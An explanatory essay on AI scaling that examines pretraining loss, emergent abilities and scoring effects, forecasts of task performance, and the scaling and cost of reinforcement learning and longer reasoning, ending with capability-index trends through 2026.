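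凤凰网 also reports Kaplan's objection that a developer can worsen a model's pretraining loss without harming the finished product, by changing how the training program reduces its adjustments towards the end of a run. He raises it because OpenAI wants to use loss to limit development, which would give companies a reason to report a worse loss. Even without that motive, two models trained with different recipes might differ by a few thousandths for reasons unrelated to their quality. The 0.002 gap between GPT-4o and o3 is within this range, but the 0.14 fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra is far outside it.

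### The unknown floor and the next stretch

The fall from 0.91 to 0.732 is a 20% reduction in total loss. The percentage reduction in reducible loss might be almost anything, because nobody knows the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code. The table below shows how much effective compute would have had to grow to get from GPT-4 to the internal model, assuming that reducible loss halves with every hundredfold increase in effective compute, as in the published Chinchilla fit.

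| Assumed floor | GPT-4's reducible loss | Internal model's reducible loss | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.73 | about 4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.23 | about 44 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.13 | about 290 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.03 | about 270,000 times |

The floor can't be zero, because no program could predict a codebase perfectly, and a floor of 0.7 would require an implausible amount of progress in under four years. Floors between these values make the same losses compatible with a wide range of compute histories. This is another reason OpenAI's chart can't confirm or refute a scaling law, since someone could choose a floor that makes the law fit almost any plausible compute history.

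The floor affects future progress more than past progress. A loss curve flattens as it nears its floor, and OpenAI expects apparent progress to slow as its models approach that point, although it argues that each small gain would then correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. So far the curve has steepened instead. This is only mildly reassuring, because a large enough increase in effective compute would steepen the curve of loss against time even if little reducible loss remained.

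OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when its models reach a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70. If the fast rate in METR's fit continued from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the rate before February 2026, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half. Which rate holds affects a forecast more than any dispute about exponents, and it depends on what OpenAI spends and discovers.

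Whether the loss keeps falling also depends on what developers decide. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. If such agreements hold, the curves will flatten in 2027, and on a chart of loss against date, a deliberate pause would look the same as a scaling law that had stopped working.

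## How lower loss becomes ability at tasks

Loss measures what a model can do only indirectly, because it is an average over a whole text, while success at a task often depends on a few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a program works, and a new model gives the right token there a probability of 90%, up from the old model's 10%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.002, which is the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on OpenAI's test. The average could also fall by much more because the new model predicts comments and indentation better, without its programs working any more often. The claim that lower loss brings new capabilities therefore needs separate evidence.

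### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which loss fell smoothly but performance on a task rose suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the scores of the smaller models.

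A flat curve can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. A model with a loss of L on each answer token gets each one right with probability e^−L. If errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability e^−10L. In the table below, the loss halves from each row to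 the next.

| Loss per answer token | Chance that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero in the first two rows and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and the second would score zero about one time in six. A researcher who saw only those two results might conclude that the models lacked the ability.

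Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking GPT-3 models of four sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong characters instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but added many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. Of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer.

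Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete at best, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long string to get right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) strengthened this objection. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Scores on MMLU, on a set of school mathematics problems and on the Chinese counterparts of both stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The threshold remained when they replaced the all-or-nothing score for the exam questions in MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with the probability that the model gave to the correct choice.

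Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 8%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model has a much lower loss on the right answer, but it gets the question wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five families of models. For about 90% of the questions in a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the choices, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each question as right or wrong lowered the correlations again.

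The scoring argument explains much of the suddenness, but it doesn't make task scores easy to predict. Strict scores are still valid when people need the whole answer to be right. A bank balance with one wrong digit is of little use to a customer, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For such tasks, the sudden rise in the last column is a real change in what the model is useful for, even though nothing sudden happened inside the model.

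### Predicting scores on particular tasks

If the relation between loss and scores were regular, a developer could measure it on small models and extend it to large ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. The relation was regular for only 18 of the tasks (39%), meaning that scores formed a straight line when plotted against a simple function of the loss. As the loss fell, scores on some of the other tasks got worse, rose and then fell, or stayed flat and then jumped. The rest were very noisy or showed no trend.

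The results also depended on which text was used to measure loss. The models in the earlier study were trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a question-answering task, RedPajama looked like the better training data when Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they used loss on computer code. This is another reason to doubt how far OpenAI's figures for code apply to other tasks.

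The 39% comes from one set of experiments and could differ in another. Lourie and colleagues found that three of the ten tasks they could compare with a second study behaved differently there. One task went from an irregular curve to a clean one, and another seemed to have no trend because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Two of the same researchers have since become more hopeful. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that small models are very sensitive to their training settings, such as how large an adjustment the program makes at each step. They could see no scaling law for loss when they tried 4 settings for each model size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256. They suggest that fits to task scores have this same difficulty and more of their own, so some of the failures may reflect careless tuning.

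There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that two models with the same loss have the same abilities. In experiments by Du and colleagues, models of different sizes that reached the same loss got about the same scores on all 12 tasks, regardless of how much text they were trained on. Lourie and colleagues report that later work extended this to models with different designs and tokenizers, as long as the training data stay the same. Frontier developers change their training data from one model to the next, so most comparisons between released models probably don't meet this condition. Lourie and colleagues add that it is often impossible to know in advance which abilities come with a given loss. The rule also has exceptions, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially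 on tasks.

A developer can also predict scores directly from compute, without predicting loss first. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) as evidence that this often works under controlled conditions. Outside those conditions, models with the same compute score very differently because their developers used different data and post-training. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the best models' scores, rather than the average, at a given amount of pretraining compute.

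They used about 5,000 open models with scores on a public leaderboard and some 2,400 more that they tested themselves, with releases up to March 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve that 98% of the models with a given compute should score below. They preferred this to the single best score because a few odd results could distort a maximum. The curve has the form

q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

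where z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at the bottom, H is the height of the climb, and a and b set where the climb happens and how steep it is. The result is an S-shape that never falls and eventually levels off. To find the curve, the fitting program penalises a model above the line 49 times as heavily as one that is equally far below it. This pushes the line upwards until only about 2% of the models remain above it.

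At 10^24 operations, the fitted curves give attainable scores of 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. To test whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked each curve against the new models in the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On mathematics, too many new models scored above the old curve.

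Mathematics differs greatly from the other tests. In a separate fit based on model size, the best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period studied. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Hooker's observation that small new models beat big old ones therefore holds much better for mathematics than for tests that require a lot of knowledge. For the same reason, a forecast of mathematics scores based on compute alone would have been far too low.

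The stability of the other four curves is weaker evidence about frontier models than it seems. Zhang and colleagues checked each curve against the next period only at levels of compute that both periods covered. They showed that the best score at a known level of compute stayed about the same for several months, but forecasting the next frontier model means predicting the score at a level nobody has reached. The check is also easy to pass. Across all six benchmarks, the curves missed the 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average, and a flat line that ignored compute missed it by only 3.6.

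### Small gains on long tasks

Most of these benchmarks consist of short questions, and on short questions a rise from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that such a rise can be very valuable when the work is long. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives

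H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p = 0.99, independently of the others, half of all runs get through about 69 steps without a failure, because ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) ≈ 69. Raising p to 0.995 doubles this to about 138 steps.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
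| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If developers halved the error rate every year, starting from 1%, accuracy would rise by half a percentage point in the first year, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. Progress would seem to be dying out on a chart of accuracy, even though the length of task doubled each year. Sinha and colleagues point out that the exponential growth in METR's time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, is compatible with shrinking gains on each step.

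This is the ten-token calculation in reverse. It holds the chance of a perfect answer fixed and shows how the possible length of the task grows as accuracy improves. Anyone who accepts p^10 as an explanation of emergent abilities therefore has a reason to take the compounding argument seriously too. Both calculations share a weakness, which is that they assume errors are independent, accuracy stays constant throughout the task, and the model never corrects a mistake.

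Sinha and colleagues measured models' accuracy over many turns of a simple task. They gave each model a list that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word, had to look up its number, and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

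Accuracy had fallen as the task went on, so the assumption of constant accuracy was false. It fell partly because the model had to keep track of more and more text. To look for another cause, the researchers inserted a chosen proportion of errors into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. The model had learned to continue text in the way the text had begun, so a record full of mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Very large models handled long, error-free records well, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

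Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate when the record of earlier turns was full of wrong answers as when it was correct. Another test measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, the accuracies per step would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, which a benchmark of single additions could hardly have distinguished.

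Because its assumptions fail in real work, the formula is too optimistic when mistakes lead to further mistakes and too pessimistic when mistakes can be corrected. A programmer who runs the tests and fixes what fails, for example, can make many errors and still finish the task. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model averages 99% accuracy per step because it is perfect on half of its tasks and 98% accurate on the rest. It would then complete about 62% of 69-step tasks, compared with the formula's 50%, and all its failures would be in the harder half. Sinha and colleagues say that success at their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient.

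The argument also starts from step accuracy, while a scaling law predicts loss, and there is no general way to convert one into the other. OpenAI's internal model gives the correct next token an average probability of 48%, but many of the tokens it misses are harmless choices of name or wording, so this doesn't mean that about half of its programming steps fail. Sinha and colleagues do show directly that larger models last for more turns, and the benefit didn't seem to shrink with size. But they had at most four sizes from any one family, and declined to call the result a scaling law. The compounding argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who infers from a flattening loss curve that models are hardly becoming more useful. But we can't use it to calculate how much more useful they will become, because we lack the most important input, a prediction of step accuracy.

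### Which ability, and when

Predictions work best for broad averages. Schaeffer and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that, in the study behind Lourie's 46 tasks, trends were clearer when results from dozens of benchmarks were combined than on individual benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced their benchmark scores to a few underlying factors. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation between models, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. A general ability does seem to grow as models scale, which is the best support for the third premise. If loss keeps falling, it is reasonable to expect models to get better at some tasks.

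Loss is a much poorer guide to which abilities will appear than to whether any will. OpenAI associates GPT-3.5's loss with fluent conversation, GPT-4's with useful step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. But Pachocki matched these abilities to losses afterwards, and he writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that they would appear at those values. He has perhaps the best view of the curve, yet he claims to know only that more abilities will come. He doesn't know which ones to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

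The breakthrough in mathematics fits the mechanisms described above. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before the breakthrough. A proof needs many steps, and one bad step can ruin it, so a gradual improvement could easily have produced a sudden run of successes. But this explanation comes after the event. To predict the date, OpenAI would have needed to know how reliable its models were at each step of such proofs, and how reliable they had to be.

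Chance plays a part too, at least in small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares sets of ten models that differ only in the random numbers used to start and run their training. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Models of the same size acquired the ability at very different points in training, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that the scores of small models trained to add numbers also fall into two distinct groups depending on the random start, even when near misses get credit. In these experiments, scale changes the odds that a model will have an ability by a given point in training.

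Researchers can predict abilities better if they know what to look for inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical designs and watched for the ability to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. This ability depends on a simpler component, which links each token to the one before it. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained the ability, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, so the method can't yet predict when a frontier model will learn to prove a new kind of theorem.

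## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models got much better at mathematics and programming while their pretraining loss barely changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from either.

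Developers have improved pretrained models by training them with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and by letting them use more computation on each answer. Both methods have their own scaling curves, but there is much less evidence for these than for the pretraining law.

### How the two methods work

A model first learns to imitate text in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly used mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a checker gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average reward is −0.5, so each correct solution is 1.5 above average and each wrong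 one is 0.5 below. Training makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, roughly in proportion to these differences. The adjusted model then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

If all 16 solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore left such problems out of the calculation. They also stopped using any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips generated solutions and the other 16 updated the model.

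The other method is to let a model do more computation when it answers, which needs no further training once the model can reason usefully. OpenAI says GPT-4's skill at working in steps motivated the company to train models specifically for that skill. A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so if it has to answer at once, it can't do more for a hard question than for an easy one. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of working, it does thousands of times as much arithmetic. It can also build on its intermediate results, or find a mistake and start again. Alternatively, the model can answer the same question many times, and a checker or a majority vote can pick the final answer.

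### Accuracy against computation per answer

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for each answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, worked out that each axis covers a factor of about 100. In both charts the points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for every factor of ten. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord found nearly the same benefit from longer reasoning in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though he notes that on some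 tests the curve is flatter or levels off below 80%.

A straight line of this kind would arise if the problems in a test varied widely in difficulty. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it needs about 1/p attempts to solve it. Ten attempts are therefore about enough for problems that it solves one time in ten, and a hundred attempts for those that it solves one time in a hundred. If the test has about as many problems at each of these levels of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems until no unsolved ones are left.

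Newer measurements show how much the slope depends on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-14B-Base up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in a set called BoxNet. It solved 3.8% of them with one attempt and 34% with 1,024, a gain of only about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. Even for the problems it solved, a user would need a checker to find a correct answer among the attempts.

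The curve also shifts from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27%, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The logarithmic rule therefore describes one model on one test, and can't be used to predict how many tokens a later model will need.

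### A training curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their study, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. A single run on a model with 8 billion parameters took 100,000 of them. They measured success on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, and described it with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for the team's final recipe. The table uses that value and adds a straight line with the same slope at the midpoint.

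| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of the total gain, S-curve | Share of the total gain, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
| 4 | 94% | 119% |
| 10 | 99% | 165% |

Most of the gain comes within a single tenfold increase in compute. Near the ceiling, the formula behaves like a power law, as in pretraining, but the gap to the ceiling shrinks much faster. Ten times as much compute cuts that gap to about a hundredth, whereas in pretraining it leaves 71% of the reducible loss under the published Chinchilla constants. A developer near the ceiling can gain almost nothing more by adding compute to the same model, problems and recipe.

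The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run, predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the success rate did level off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted 100%, or 74% if the team left out the earliest part. But the formula's forecast covered only a doubling of compute. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, the team extrapolated from 16,000 hours to 45,000, slightly less than a tripling.

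Some design choices changed the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, and replacing DAPO, a popular formula for weighting the corrections, with either of two newer formulas raised it considerably. Larger batches of problems and longer reasoning also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a developer who compared methods only on short runs would choose wrongly. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Other choices mainly affected speed, such as how to average the corrections, how to rescale the rewards, and whether some chips could keep generating solutions while others updated the model.

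This division depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their final version, most of the resulting versions reached about the same ceiling. Even the extra digits made little difference to the small model, though they helped Llama-4 Scout. A plateau in reinforcement learning may therefore come from a fault in the method, and a developer can't tell from the curve alone whether the model has reached its limit.

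### Rival fits from 2026

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) questions whether anyone can locate the ceiling in advance. The S-curve flattens only after a very long run, so the paper instead fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute. As the table shows, the two curves stay within about five points of each other between half and twice the midpoint, but beyond that the S-curve levels off while the line keeps rising. Cheng and colleagues derive both curves as approximations to one simplified model of training. They find that the fits predict later training better for some training problems and tests than for others.

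*Understanding Reasoning* also links these gains to pretraining. After a lot of reinforcement learning, a model's score closely followed its pretraining loss. For models with 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data to fit the S-curve, the curve's ceiling also followed the loss. If this holds for frontier models, reinforcement learning can't replace better pretraining indefinitely, and the fall in pretraining loss in 2026 should have raised the ceiling.

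*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a more regular pattern, in which the best model size and settings such as the batch size follow power laws in training compute. These power laws help developers decide how to use a given amount of compute, but they don't predict how capable the resulting model will be.

Cheng and colleagues also tested what the training adds by comparing Qwen and Gemma models before and after training them on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model did better with one attempt but worse with 1,024. Training had made some successes much more frequent but reduced the use of rarer approaches that occasionally worked. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

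The result on BoxNet was the opposite. Training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts, so it increased the number of problems the model could solve. These models trained for only 200 steps, compared with 7,400 in Khatri's longest run, so the results don't show what much longer training can add.

### Little information and a running cost

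Ord thinks reinforcement learning scales poorly, partly because a model receives so little information from it. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford Martin AIGI, he estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. This is consistent with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats, or about 2.8 bits. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong verdict supplies at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the solution is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million.

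Dwarkesh Patel adds that for most of training, finding out whether an attempt succeeded provides very little information. A model that succeeds 1% of the time can learn at most about 0.08 bits per attempt on average, because it nearly always fails. Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits and don't measure how much a model learns. One bit about whether a proof works may also be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum comment, and scoring partial success would provide more bits.

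A reader of the online version of Ord's essay *How well does RL scale* pointed out that this argument doesn't explain the slope, because a constant disadvantage shifts a curve along a logarithmic axis without making it flatter. Ord agreed and suggested that longer solutions could help explain the slope. During training, the solutions of DeepSeek's R1 grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope. Ord had estimated that reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, so this explains only part of the gap.

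His argument about compute doesn't depend on the information theory. At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because they used so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase brings the total to only 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

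Ord estimates that matching the gain from one past GPT generation would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. I would give this figure little weight in a forecast because it combines several rough conversions.

Ord also claims that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making long reasoning productive. He estimates that the first reasoning models could make use of about 30 times as many tokens as before, and that this contributed much more than the improvement at a fixed reasoning length. Longer reasoning adds to a company's costs every time someone asks a question, unlike training, which is a one-time expense.

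### What ten times the tokens buys

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens per answer at $10 per million tokens, a price that a commenter on Ord's essay gives for GPT-5. Each answer costs 10 cents. With ten times the tokens, each costs $1, and on a trend line like o1's, accuracy might rise from 35% to 65%. A hundred questions then cost $100 instead of $10, so each of the 30 extra correct answers costs $3. At 100 tokens a second, the wait for an answer grows from under two minutes to about 17. A further tenfold increase would bring accuracy to 95% at $10 a question, leaving at most five percentage points to gain.

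An engineer might gladly pay $3 for a correct answer to a hard problem, but for a service that answers a million questions a day, reasoning ten times longer on each one would raise the daily bill from $100,000 to $1 million. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement. If that raised a training bill from $1 million to $100 million, it would pay for itself after about 110 million questions. This assumes that the training doesn't also lengthen the answers, which Ord argues it usually does.

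Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often need long and expensive reasoning, but doubts that the cost will stay high. It estimates very roughly that better methods and hardware cut the price of reaching a given level of capability by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the $1 answer would cost 10 cents again in 12 to 17 months. The FrontierMath comparison supports the lower end of that estimate. GPT-5.2 needed just over a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

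Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score falls fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Existing abilities get cheaper while the newest remain expensive, so Epoch's reply applies more to users who can wait than to a developer trying to reach a new level now.

Models also use more tokens because they take on bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for measuring a model's cost relative to that of a person doing the same work. If a model uses ten times the tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, that relative cost hasn't changed. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this sustainable kind, but illustrates the argument with invented data. For tasks with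 easily checked results, its guess is that beyond some point, doubling the length of task a model can complete might take eight times the compute. The relative cost would then quadruple with each doubling, which is the situation Ord worries about.

Developers can also collect long solutions from a strong model, keep the correct ones, and train another model to imitate them. The second model learns from every token of a solution, instead of only from whether the final answer is correct, which avoids much of the inefficiency Ord describes. Epoch AI lists this as one reason costs fall, but warns that such models seem more brittle and tend to look better on benchmarks than in general use.

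Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma and a smaller Qwen model on 40,000 correct mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Outside mathematics, Gemma got worse across the tasks, while the smaller Qwen model improved on some and got worse on others. This method can make a costly skill cheaper, but a model may lose other skills.

### How far these curves support a forecast

Epoch AI calls the evidence behind Ord's slope thin, and notes that Khatri's recipe climbed more than twice as steeply as a common alternative. The difference between Khatri's curve and OpenAI's may be even greater. Ord reads a chart for o3 as showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. If accuracy starts at zero and has a ceiling of 100%, Khatri's formula needs a B of about 0.33 to fit that rise, compared with 2 in Khatri's own experiments. The two values come from different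 models and problems, so they don't contradict each other, but neither can be assumed to hold for reinforcement learning in general.

The pretraining law is supported over a wider range of compute, since Kaplan's trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Khatri's team fitted its longest curve between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, which is still less than two orders of magnitude in total. OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3 cover about four orders of magnitude, but their axes have no numbers.

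Ceilings also matter much sooner in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Khatri's 65% ceiling left about a third of the solutions wrong, and more training of the same kind would not have helped. A score of 100%, by contrast, is only the limit of a test, and a harder test may show further progress. Pretraining also has a limit, the irreducible loss, but no published curve has visibly reached it.

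These curves describe tasks that the developer chose. Training on the same mathematics problems changed Qwen's and Gemma's performance on many other tasks in opposite directions, so better results in mathematics don't imply better results elsewhere. Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretrained models.

The experiments justify forecasting the results of another doubling or tripling of compute, if the model, recipe and kind of problem stay the same. Progress beyond that depends on better base models, better recipes and new tasks to train on, and the curves don't predict how quickly developers will find these.

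## What measured capabilities have done since 2023

A forecaster can record how each new model does on a set of tests and extrapolate the trend, without using a scaling law or knowing the models' loss or training compute. The test results also reflect the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The weakness of this method is that tasks a computer can mark often don't resemble the work people care about.

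### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is informative for only a short time, because almost every model fails it at first and almost every model passes it later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, which makes it well suited to studying trends, as *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, points out. The index rests on a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

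expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A fitting program chooses all the values together so that the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 88%. The benchmark would hardly distinguish between models above 170, but a harder one could. Scores from models that took both tests let the program place the two benchmarks on the same scale.

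GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 16 a year since. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to before GPT-5. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later page, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore rose quickly while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed.

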